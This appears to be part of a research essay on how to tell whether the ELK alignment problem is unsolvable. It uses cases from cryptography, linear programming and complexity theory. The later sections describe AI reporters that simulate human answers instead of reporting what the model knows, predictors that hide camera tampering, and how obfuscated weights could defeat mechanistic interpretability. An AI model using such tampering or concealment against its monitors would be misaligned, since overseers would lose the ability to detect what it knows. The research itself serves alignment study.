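Anthropic published quantum algorithms for certain lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithms exploit extra algebraic structure and work only when a measure of that structure, its degree, is extremely large. Standard encryption schemes use degrees of 256 to 1,024. The 2020 construction of iO relied on an assumption about lattices without this structure, and the later version doesn't need that assumption. A quantum computer could break the construction anyway through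 its bilinear maps, so the security claim covered only ordinary computers.

The second result could be more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, but didn't name any algorithm. Cryptographers build bilinear maps from elliptic curves, which also protect much internet traffic. Until the companies publish more, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the assumption about bilinear maps.

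The third is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson mentions. The construction of iO uses a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Recovering the input is the kind of search problem that the hypothesis was about, but the construction relies on a weaker assumption. It only requires that an attack on an *n*-bit input take about 2 to the power *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps for some *c* above zero, however small. An algorithm that took 2 to the power √*n* steps would refute the hypothesis, but the assumption could still hold with *c* = 0.1. The refutation alone therefore doesn't break the construction, although a much faster algorithm would.

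### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of variables under linear limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, from 1979, does this efficiently, but the number of arithmetic steps it takes depends on how many digits the data have. If the factory states its prices to a thousand decimal places instead of two, the method takes more steps, and each step takes longer.

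A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and limits, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. For decades nobody could find one or prove that none existed. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released one that its AI model had found.

Much of the earlier search had focused on the simplex method. The possible solutions to a linear program form a polyhedron, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner towards better solutions. A pivot rule determines which edge to take. Researchers proposed many pivot rules, and for most of the best-known ones, someone eventually constructed a polyhedron on which the rule takes far too many steps. This closely resembles builder-breaker research, with the pivot rule as the proposal and the polyhedron as the counterexample.

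### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A different result, released the same day, ruled out every pivot rule at once. It concerned the diameter of a polyhedron, the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. A cube has diameter 3. If even the shortest route between two corners is very long, the simplex method can't be fast under any pivot rule.

In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with *n* facets (flat sides) in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. The cube meets this limit exactly, with a diameter of 6 − 3 = 3. Ziegler (2012) recounts the early history, including the first counterexample, an unbounded polyhedron that Klee and Walkup found in 1967. In 2010, Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture for bounded polyhedra as well. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that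 Santos's method gives diameters about 5% above Hirsch's limit.

An excess of 5% hardly matters for the simplex method, so researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says only that the diameter is at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*. Huiberts reports that some researchers expected it to be true, some expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet either way. In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai led Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried and failed to settle the conjecture.

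Two partial results from earlier in 2026 pointed in opposite directions, but neither settled the main question. In February, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proved a polynomial limit for a relaxed version of the problem, in which a route can also cut through the interior. In July, Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, gave a negative result for a restricted version that allows only "coherent" paths, which mathematicians had studied since 1992.

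OpenAI's model then disproved the conjecture by constructing polyhedra whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Huiberts calls the result "remarkably strong" because the routes stay too long even if each step can jump between any two corners of the same face, as long as the face's dimension stays within a slowly growing limit. The smallest of these polyhedra has about 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions, according to an AI model that Huiberts asked. No search through small examples would have reached it, so the lack of a small counterexample was very weak evidence for the conjecture.

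No simplex method that only moves along edges between exact corners can be efficient on every polyhedron. If researchers had proved this in 2010, many might have given up hope of a strongly polynomial algorithm, even though one existed. The pivot rules shared a fatal weakness because they were all rules for the same method. Even within the simplex method, Huiberts and colleagues had already found a version that avoids the problem by slightly perturbing the limits. It runs in polynomial time, though not strongly polynomial time.

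The same release also settled the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which Polymath10, another collaboration led by Kalai, had tried to prove in 2015 and 2016. The conjecture is about how many sets we can collect before three or more of them must overlap in a particular pattern. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that it is true. The collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was false, had a similar record of failure.

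### Conjectures that rest on failure

In complexity theory, researchers often conjecture that a problem has no fast algorithm because nobody has found one. Several such conjectures were tested in the autumn of 2026.

One success was proving VP ≠ VNP, the statement that the permanent of a matrix has no small arithmetic circuit, meaning no short recipe of additions and multiplications. The permanent is defined much like the determinant, which does have a small circuit. Nobody had found one for the permanent in more than forty years, and the new proofs show that the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial. Aaronson notes that the proofs finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". They don't use a large research programme that other mathematicians had developed for this question. People may need a long time to see how to apply the right technique,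 even when it is old.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had similar support and was false. A less dramatic example is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target. Since 1974, the fastest known general method had taken roughly 2 to the power 0.5*n* steps. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a new algorithm that takes about 2 to the power 0.49*n*. The improvement is small, but it shows that 0.5 was not the limit, despite fifty years of failure to beat it.

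These examples are few, but they suggest that the breadth of an impossibility claim matters. Repeated failure to find any efficient circuit supported a broad claim that turned out to be true. In the other two cases, people had assumed that the best known methods were roughly the best possible, which is a much more precise claim. Repeated failure to improve on a method can't easily show whether it is at the limit or slightly short of it.

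### How long conjectures stay open

Individual cases are easy to choose selectively, so larger samples are useful. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes data on conjectures that the research group AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that also counts the years an unsolved conjecture has been open so far. The share of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years.

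Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia. They found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, so they simulated catalogues with the same growth and looked for waiting times that reproduced the real data. The best exponential fit had a rate of 0.01 a year, so an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled in any year. The average wait is then 100 years and the half-life about 69.

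| Years since someone posed the conjecture | Still open, Hisano and Sornette's rate | Still open, AI Impacts half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 97% |
| 20 | 82% | 89% |
| 50 | 61% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 55% |

ELK is about five years old. If it were typical of the conjectures in these samples, we would expect it to still be open whether or not it has a solution. Both studies count a disproof as settling a conjecture, so they bear on Christiano's hope that theory problems get resolved one way or the other, but not on which way they get resolved.

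If the curve were exponential, a conjecture that has been open for a century would be as likely to be answered next year as a new one, so age would not be a sign of impossibility. But the data don't establish that the curve is exponential. Hisano and Sornette tried three other curves, which fitted about as well, and chose the exponential for its simplicity. They said they couldn't draw a meaningful conclusion because they had too little data and the number of mathematicians kept changing.

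They nevertheless gave a best guess of 41% that someone would settle P vs NP by 2024. That is the chance of an answer within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, at a rate of 0.01 per year. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. At the same rate, the chance of an answer in the remaining twelve was only 11%, so it is unsurprising that P vs NP is still open.

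### Which problems become famous

The larger problem with both samples is that they come from Wikipedia, which tends to omit conjectures that were proved quickly. If someone proves a conjecture within a few months, it becomes an ordinary theorem and few people remember that it was ever a conjecture. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was also missing many conjectures that had taken between a few years and a few decades to prove.

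Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 problems. They solve 900 within five years, then solve the other 100 at a rate of 1% a year. If only the hard 100 become famous, someone who studies the famous problems will think that a new problem has about a 5% chance of being solved within five years, when the true chance is about 90%. A problem that is still open after five years is one of the hard 100, but it may still be solvable.

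Other biases work in the opposite direction. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make waits look shorter than they were. The effect is strongest in a sample that contains only solved problems. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* was based on 18 solved problems and gave P vs NP about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024.

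The histories of obfuscation and the Hirsch conjecture are also a biased sample. We know about them because they were resolved, whereas a neglected problem that people tried for ten years and abandoned leaves little trace. These cases show that repeated failure can precede either outcome, but we can't use them to estimate how often each one happens.

### What AI provers change

AI provers have recently shown that when a problem has been open for decades, generations of experts have often not tried everything reasonable. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had proposed in 1939. Under the conjecture, any polynomial map that passes a certain test at every point can be reversed. Fortune (2026) explains that the counterexample passes the test everywhere but sends three different points to the same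 place, so it can't be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the counterexample, which people had failed to find in 87 years of effort, was only 216 characters long.

In other cases, people had tried many variations of one approach. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For decades, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 with a network of 1,581 points, which others reduced to 509. OpenAI's model later ruled out 5 by proving that any colouring with five colours would lead to a particularly well-behaved one, and then that no well-behaved one exists. Gasarch had assumed that the model did it by searching for a larger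 network. People could have tried any number of networks and learned little about whether this proof existed.

The pace of solutions has also changed. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, people would solve about 40 of 4,000 open problems a year. OpenAI's model fully solved roughly 230 of the 4,000 major problems it attempted, which would have taken nearly six years at the old rate. The two sets of problems aren't strictly comparable, but the old rate clearly depended on who was looking for answers and how.

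Old problems still aren't usually easy, but if nobody has tried a strong AI prover on a problem, fifty years without a solution is weaker evidence of difficulty than we would have thought in 2020. The evidence is stronger if strong provers have also failed. ELK can't be tested this way yet, because nobody has written a statement of it that a proof checker could use.

### What separated the solvable cases from the impossible ones

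| Problem | Record beforehand | Expectations | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual black-box obfuscation | 25 years of mostly informal discussion | Cryptographers hoped for revolutionary uses | A proof that it is impossible (2001) |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | No candidate for 12 years, then many broken ones | Attacks kept lowering confidence | A construction from older assumptions (2020) |
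| Strongly polynomial linear programming | Decades of work, much of it on pivot rules | Many hoped for a better simplex method | An algorithm (2026) |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | No proof or disproof, and partial results pointing both ways | Divided, and most wouldn't bet | A disproof (2026) |

Neither the length of the record nor the number of failures distinguishes these cases. Expert opinion would have been little help with the Hirsch conjecture.

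The scope of the counterexamples was more informative. The proof against virtual black boxes relies only on the requirement that an obfuscator produce code that still works. The attacks on iO candidates exploited particular multilinear maps and generators, which builders could replace. Similarly, each bad polyhedron defeated a particular pivot rule. The Hirsch disproof defeated all the pivot rules together, but only because they move along edges, which a linear programming algorithm doesn't have to do. For any counterexample, we can therefore ask which of the features it relies on are part of the problem and which belong only to the methods people have tried. This test is less useful before anyone has found the general argument, as in 2000, when nobody could have pointed to the proof against virtual black boxes.

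The repairs also followed different patterns. Researchers working on iO kept the same goal and reduced the degree of the maps they needed, from high to 3 and then to 2. Mathematicians working on the Hirsch conjecture weakened the claim itself, from all polyhedra to bounded ones and then from *n* − *d* to any polynomial, and each version proved false. An outsider could have seen either pattern at the time. But weakening a goal isn't a reliable sign of failure, because the weaker goal can be achievable. The relaxed version of the Hirsch conjecture was true, and iO itself began as a weaker version of black-box obfuscation.

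Work on ELK has followed the first pattern to a small extent. Entrants to the contest kept the goal and blocked the simplest hidden messages, and the breaker then needed further assumptions about what a reporter could compute. But ELK has no equivalent of the degree to measure how much of the problem is left, and the remaining counterexamples may be sound.

The mathematical cases are a good model for ELK in that they have to meet something like ARC's worst-case standard. An obfuscator has to withstand every efficient attacker, and a strongly polynomial algorithm has to be fast on every linear program. But cryptographers can base a construction on problems that attackers have studied for decades. An ELK builder who wants to assume that translation is simpler than simulation can rely only on a few years of argument among a small group of researchers.

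The closest parallel is program obfuscation before 2001, when cryptographers wanted programs that nobody could understand but hadn't settled what that meant. Under one definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, the goal was impossible to achieve for all programs, but under another, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), it was achievable if a few old assumptions hold. Cryptographers couldn't have learned this from a list of broken obfuscators, because they hadn't yet separated the two goals. After iO was defined in 2001, they took another 19 years to construct it from those assumptions.

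## Ways to look for a proof of unsolvability

People were sure that nobody could trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass long before anyone proved it. Bill Gasarch adds, in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, that they had no idea what such a proof would look like. He had recently been in a similar position. In October 2026, OpenAI showed that two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied with work that grows no faster than about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. If 35 days had passed without an improvement, Gasarch would have started to believe that 2.25 was the limit. It never occurred to him that someone might prove this, but OpenAI did in November.

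Four approaches to finding a proof that ELK is unsolvable have produced at least partial results, on ELK or on similar problems.

### Two situations that look the same

The most direct approach is to find two situations in which the builder's method gets exactly the same information but should give different answers. The method will give the same answer in both, so the breaker can show that it is wrong in one of them without knowing how it works.

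Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, has a toy circuit that shows this. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and let *h*<sub>*x*</sub> and *h*<sub>*y*</sub> be 1 if someone has hacked camera *x* or camera *y*. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

*x* = *d* OR *h*<sub>*x*</sub>
*y* = *d* OR *h*<sub>*y*</sub>

A reporter that outputs *d* is honest. One that outputs "*x* AND *y*" only reports what the cameras show, so it is wrong when the diamond is gone and both cameras are hacked. In this version, a method might be able to find *d*, because *d* affects both cameras and each hack affects only one camera.

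Now suppose that the two hacks always happen together, so that a single variable *h* replaces them:

*x* = *d* OR *h*
*y* = *d* OR *h*

If we swap *d* and *h*, the circuit stays the same. Those names are ours. The predictor just has two variables, call them *u* and *v*, and either could be the diamond.

| *u* | *v* | Cameras show | Truth if *u* is the diamond | Truth if *v* is the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
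| 1 | 0 | Diamond | Present | Gone |
| 0 | 1 | Diamond | Gone | Present |
| 1 | 1 | Diamond | Present | Present |
| 0 | 0 | No diamond | Gone | Gone |

A method that sees only the circuit can't be right in the top row under both readings. Randomizing doesn't help, because a method that says "present" with probability *q* is wrong with probability 1 − *q* under one reading and *q* under the other, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A cautious reporter could vouch for the diamond only when *u* and *v* are both 1, since the two readings agree there. But that is the unusual case in which someone hacked the cameras and left the diamond alone, so the reporter would refuse to vouch for a diamond in an untouched vault.

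Xu doesn't conclude from this that ELK is unsolvable. When a problem turns out to be impossible in a simplified model, he goes back to the real case, checks whether it still looks solvable, and asks what structure it has that the model lacks. He compares this with NP-hard problems, which are thought to have no fast general solution, although people often solve particular instances very quickly.

The toy circuit has no training data. If the diamond was present and the cameras were intact in every trusted episode, one variable was always 1 and the other always 0, and a method could use this to find the variable that normally makes the cameras show a diamond. The circuit also contains only two cameras, whereas a real hack needs a hacker, who affects other things that the predictor tracks. A breaker who wants a proof about the real problem has to add these features to both situations and show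 that the situations still match. For instance, the training data would not help if unnoticed hacks had been as common in training as real diamonds. Xu's question also applies to the 2026 impossibility theorem for ELK, which is about causal diagrams.

### A solution that would break something hard

Often a method with unlimited computing time could tell the two situations apart. The breaker can then try to show that doing so would require solving a problem that researchers believe has no fast solution.

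One argument for unsolvability comes from obfuscation. Mechanistic analysis tries to work out how a model behaves from its weights, without assuming that its behaviour on new inputs will resemble its behaviour on old ones. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible. It concludes that if someone could scramble a model's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis "would be hopeless in the worst case".

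The post describes iO as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour, which is really the unachievable black-box definition. But the weaker promise of iO, that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs someone obfuscated, is enough for an argument about ELK:

1. Take two predictors of the same size that predict the same footage for every plan. They also agree about what really happens in every training episode.
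2. For one new plan, both predict footage of a diamond. The first predicts it because the diamond will be there, and the second because someone will have hacked the cameras.
3. Toss a coin to choose one of the predictors, obfuscate it, and give the result to the builder's method.
4. If the method reports correctly 90% of the time, we can use its answers to tell which predictor we obfuscated 90% of the time.
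5. If the obfuscation is secure, no efficient procedure can do noticeably better than 50%.

So any efficient method that starts from the obfuscated predictor fails about half the time on at least one of the two cases. The argument is the same as for the toy circuit, except that here someone with enough computing time could tell the two cases apart.

A builder could object that a scrambled predictor no longer knows where the diamond is, and that ELK only requires eliciting what the model knows. The objection may be right, but nobody can settle it without a definition of knowledge.

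The argument also depends on several conditions. The obfuscation has to be secure, and the known construction rests on assumptions that nobody has proved. This is normal in the field. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) explains that researchers lack the tools to prove strong limits outright, so they show that a problem is hard *if* some assumption holds. It gives two examples:

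- Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The known methods take time that grows with about the square of the text's length, and a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that nothing does much better.
- A vertex cover is a set of points in a network that touches every link. An easy method finds one at most twice as large as necessary. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably better ratio.

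Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, thought that nobody was likely to disprove these assumptions soon, and a reader in 2016 would have had trouble telling which of the two limits was safer. The later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refutes its stronger form, so the limit on edit distance has lost its support, although a faster method may not exist. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, counts the Unique Games Conjecture as proved, so the limit on vertex cover now needs only P ≠ NP.

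The argument also needs scrambled weights and, as with the obfuscated human simulator, nobody has shown that gradient descent would produce them.

Finally, the cryptographic argument covers only methods that start from the finished weights. Whoever did the scrambling could have kept a note of which predictor they used, which would tell the two apart, but the note can't be worked out from the result. ARC therefore plans to watch the model during training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. An impossibility proof for ELK as a whole would also have to cover methods like that.

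### Making the builder's hope precise

Builders often rely on a general belief that, if true, would make their method work. If they state it exactly, a breaker can try to refute it. A refutation would remove the support for every method that depends on it.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that when sensors show a diamond, tampering always produces those readings through a different mechanism than a real diamond would, so that developers could notice when a plan looks good for an unusual reason. This requires an efficient test that can tell the two mechanisms apart. In a post for ARC, Christiano asked whether such a test always exists for distinct mechanisms. His hardest case comes from testing whether numbers are prime.

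The Fermat test takes a number *n*, picks a random smaller number *a*, and computes the remainder when *a*<sup>*n*</sup> is divided by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail within a few choices of *a*. For example, 2<sup>15</sup> leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails with *a* = 2.

The number 561 passes for every *a*, even though 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime *p* that doesn't divide *a*, the power *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, the values of *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*<sup>560</sup> also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide *a*, and *a*<sup>561</sup> leaves the same remainder as *a*. If the prime does divide *a*, both remainders are 0. Since 3, 11 and 17 all divide *a*<sup>561</sup> − *a*, so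 does 561.

Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers. They pass the test because of a coincidence among their factors, which is a different mechanism from the one that makes primes pass. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to footage of the diamond, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to a hacked camera.

Carmichael numbers are very rare, but a search can still return them more often than primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. Suppose we ask an AI for a number in that range that passes the Fermat test and has another property, which holds for one prime in 10,000 and for every Carmichael number. About 8 primes and all 43 Carmichael numbers qualify, so 84% of the acceptable answers are not prime. A planner that searches for actions that produce good-looking footage could select tampering for the same reason.

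In this case there is a way out. The Miller–Rabin test looks at the steps leading up to *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Take *a* = 2 and keep halving the exponent:

| Power | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>560</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>280</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>140</sup> | 67 |

Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1 (here 560), because 561 would divide (*r* − 1)(*r* + 1) for any square root *r*, and a prime that divides a product has to divide one of its factors. So 561 can't be prime. The calculation also gives its factors, since 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17.

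Another near miss involves the determinant. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. It can be zero because the second column is all zeros, or by coincidence, as when 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0. To find out which, we can replace the nonzero entries with random numbers. The determinant will still be zero if the second column is all zeros, but it will almost certainly change to a nonzero number if the original zero was a coincidence.

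Christiano put the chance at only about 20% that an efficient test can always distinguish a function's distinct mechanisms, in some formal sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and very few statements that sweeping are true. He didn't know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient test to distinguish them, but he thought this was weak evidence, because counterexamples are hard to find in general and nobody had said exactly what "distinct mechanisms" are. Without a definition, outsiders had to work through a lot of vague philosophy before they could start looking, and people might redraw the categories to avoid any awkward example.

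Even if a test exists, it may be harder to find than the mechanism. People knew the Fermat test long before they found a reliable test in the 1970s. Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the Fermat test automatically into either of the two stronger tests he considered. If gradient descent can learn the equivalent of the Fermat test but not of Miller–Rabin, the claim could be true and developers would still be unable to find the test they need.

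A counterexample in which no efficient procedure can recognise tampering would undermine most proposals in the ELK report, which try to find a loss function that rewards honest answers. Training couldn't produce an honest reporter, however well one would have scored. Interpretability would have the same problem. Even so, this might not show that ELK is unsolvable. A predictor that can't distinguish a real diamond from a hacked camera arguably doesn't know which it is predicting, so its reporter has nothing to reveal. Christiano thought the failure would be just as dangerous whatever we called it, but the label matters a great deal to someone trying to prove that a particular formulation is unsolvable.

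### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which states a related but more precise hope. He started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

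Neyman's version is about reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Take a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let *Z*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm *V*, running in polynomial time, which takes a circuit and an advice string and either accepts or rejects, such that:

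- for every circuit *C* with property *Z*, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists

The advice string has the job of pointing out the structure that explains the coincidence.

To see why *Z* is a coincidence, take *n* = 20. About a trillion inputs (2<sup>40</sup>) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million such cases. The chance that there are none is roughly *e* to the power −2<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>455,000</sup>.

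Some circuits do have the property, and the reason can be easy to point out. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, explains in a comment that the property is meant to be so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. Neyman suggests building random circuits from *n*<sup>2</sup> layers of three-bit gates. For *n* = 20, there are at most about 10<sup>70,000</sup> such circuits. If each has a 1 in 10<sup>455,000</sup> chance of having the property, that is far too few for us to expect even one that does.

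The conjecture is believable because it allows *V* to wrongly accept 1% of random circuits. If *V* had to reject every circuit that lacked *Z*, the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP, roughly that whenever a "yes" answer has a short proof, so does a "no", which few complexity theorists believe. The argument starts with any circuit *D* that has *n* input bits and one output bit, and builds from it a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of *n* bits. The new circuit leaves its input unchanged if *D* outputs 1 on the first block, and otherwise flips every bit of the third block. An input ending in *n* zeros keeps those zeros only if *D* outputs 1, so the new circuit has property *Z* exactly when *D* never outputs 1. (A footnote in Neyman's post has this the wrong way round.) *V* could therefore check short proofs that a circuit never outputs 1, which would make NP equal to coNP.

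Neyman arrived at this version after others had failed for uninteresting reasons. The first, about circuits that output 1 on every input, was useless because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, and because *V* could try a few inputs and needed no advice. ARC also tried a version about counting triangles in networks, which turned out to be true, but only because networks of that kind were too simple. Neyman thinks the current version could also turn out to be true for an unsatisfying reason, and would then revise it. A refutation of one exact statement may therefore show only that its wording was wrong.

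No proof or refutation had appeared by early December 2026, and there are reasons to expect neither soon. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out a circuit that has property *Z* by luck. People might still find a *V* that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* explains why a refutation would also be hard. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property *Z* has a short proof of it, so the conjecture is true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP.

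That post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false. It shows that, given one more assumption, the conjecture implies a version in which *V* is wrong about as small a share of the circuits without *Z* as we like, so the conjecture is stronger than the 99% suggests. But each round of the argument multiplies the exponent in the bound on *V*'s running time. If a round removes a tenth of the remaining errors and doubles the exponent, getting from 1% down to 0.1% takes 22 rounds and multiplies the exponent by about four million. So the stronger version doesn't turn into NP = coNP, and it is unclear how much it should make us doubt the conjecture.

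Neyman notes in a comment that someone could give a refutation by showing that every *V* misses some circuit, without saying which. The circuit could differ for each *V*, just as the case in a general counterexample depends on the proposal. ARC experimented with a kind of circuit that a commenter suggested, and the small ones satisfied the property for very obvious reasons. That is mild support, but we would expect the structure to be easiest to see in small circuits.

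Random circuits differ greatly from AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, studied a closer case by working out when a random neural network behaves like a random function. In wide, deep networks with suitable settings, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function (the rule each artificial neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only after subtracting about 0.4 from its output. Dunbar and Aaronson propose using such networks in a new version of the conjecture, and argue that if it were false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. Trained networks are not random, though, so even this version would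 provide only indirect evidence about them.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, now separates two claims that the 2022 hope combined. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds to the much riskier claim that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. The conjecture concerns only the first claim, because it requires that a suitable advice string exists, not that anyone can find it. Neyman says that if someone refuted the conjecture, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. A refutation would seriously undermine one way of solving ELK, but other ways would remain.

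### Proving that a technique can't work

A breaker who can't show that a problem is unsolvable may still be able to show that a class of techniques won't settle it. Complexity theorists call this a barrier result and have several for P vs NP. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (新智元, 2026) lists relativization (1975), natural proofs (1994) and algebrization (2008), which extends relativization to some algebraic methods.

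An oracle is an imaginary box that answers any question of some fixed type in a single step. Many proofs about computers remain valid if every computer in the proof gets the same oracle, and a technique relativizes if it produces only such proofs. As Gasarch explains, some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different, so relativizing techniques can't settle whether P equals NP.

One oracle that makes P and NP equal can solve any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took. Searching through all the possible solutions to an NP problem takes a long time but little memory, so the oracle can do it immediately. A computer with this oracle can therefore find solutions quickly as well as check them.

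For an oracle that makes them different, suppose that for each length *n* the box contains either one random *n*-bit password or none, and answers only whether a given string is the password. Someone who has a 100-bit password can confirm with one query that it exists, but a computer without it has to try about 10<sup>30</sup> strings to find out whether there is one.

A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would still be valid with the first oracle, where P = NP, so it must contain a mistake. A relativizing proof that P = NP would contradict the second oracle, where P ≠ NP. A proof of either answer therefore has to use some fact about computation that can fail when an oracle is added. The two oracles are hypothetical, and they don't settle which answer is right for ordinary computers.

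The natural proofs barrier applies to a different strategy. To show that a function needs a large circuit, researchers usually look for a property that the function has and functions with small circuits lack. The properties they found tended to be easy to check from the function's full table of values, and most random functions had them too. But a pseudorandom function has a small circuit, and no efficient test can tell its table from a random one. A random table would probably have the property and the pseudorandom table wouldn't, so checking for the property would tell them apart. Therefore, if secure pseudorandom functions exist, no property of this kind can separate P from NP.

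Like the argument from obfuscation, this barrier is conditional, and it depends on the sort of hardness that people were trying to prove. If P = NP, there are no secure pseudorandom functions and the barrier disappears, but then P ≠ NP is false and can't be proved.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show how people can get past a barrier. Leslie Valiant had suggested an algebraic approach because it might be easier (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Both proofs compress the problem in a complicated way and finish with diagonalisation, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson says this last step should be what avoids the natural proofs barrier. That barrier applies to proofs that rely on properties most functions share, whereas diagonalisation constructs one special function. He didn't yet know how the proofs avoid an algebraic version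 of relativisation, and a reader asked whether such a version exists at all. The simplest form of diagonalisation relativises, so anyone who abandoned diagonalisation entirely because of the 1975 result would have given up an ingredient of the eventual proofs.

Barriers also don't show how close an answer is, and experts disagree about it. In June 2026, Fortnow said that nobody had a viable line of attack on P vs NP. He advised people to first try proving something much easier, that no algorithm solves the standard NP problem SAT in quadratic time, and added that they wouldn't succeed at that either. After the VP ≠ VNP result, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quoted Aaronson as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the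 Crown* (2026), Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

ELK already has a small barrier result. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every example that humans can label correctly, so no method that scores reporters only on those answers can rank the honest direct translator higher. Like the oracle results, this leaves open whether the problem is solvable, but any new proposal has to use something else, such as the reporter's inner workings, its behaviour on unlabelled cases or the course of its training.

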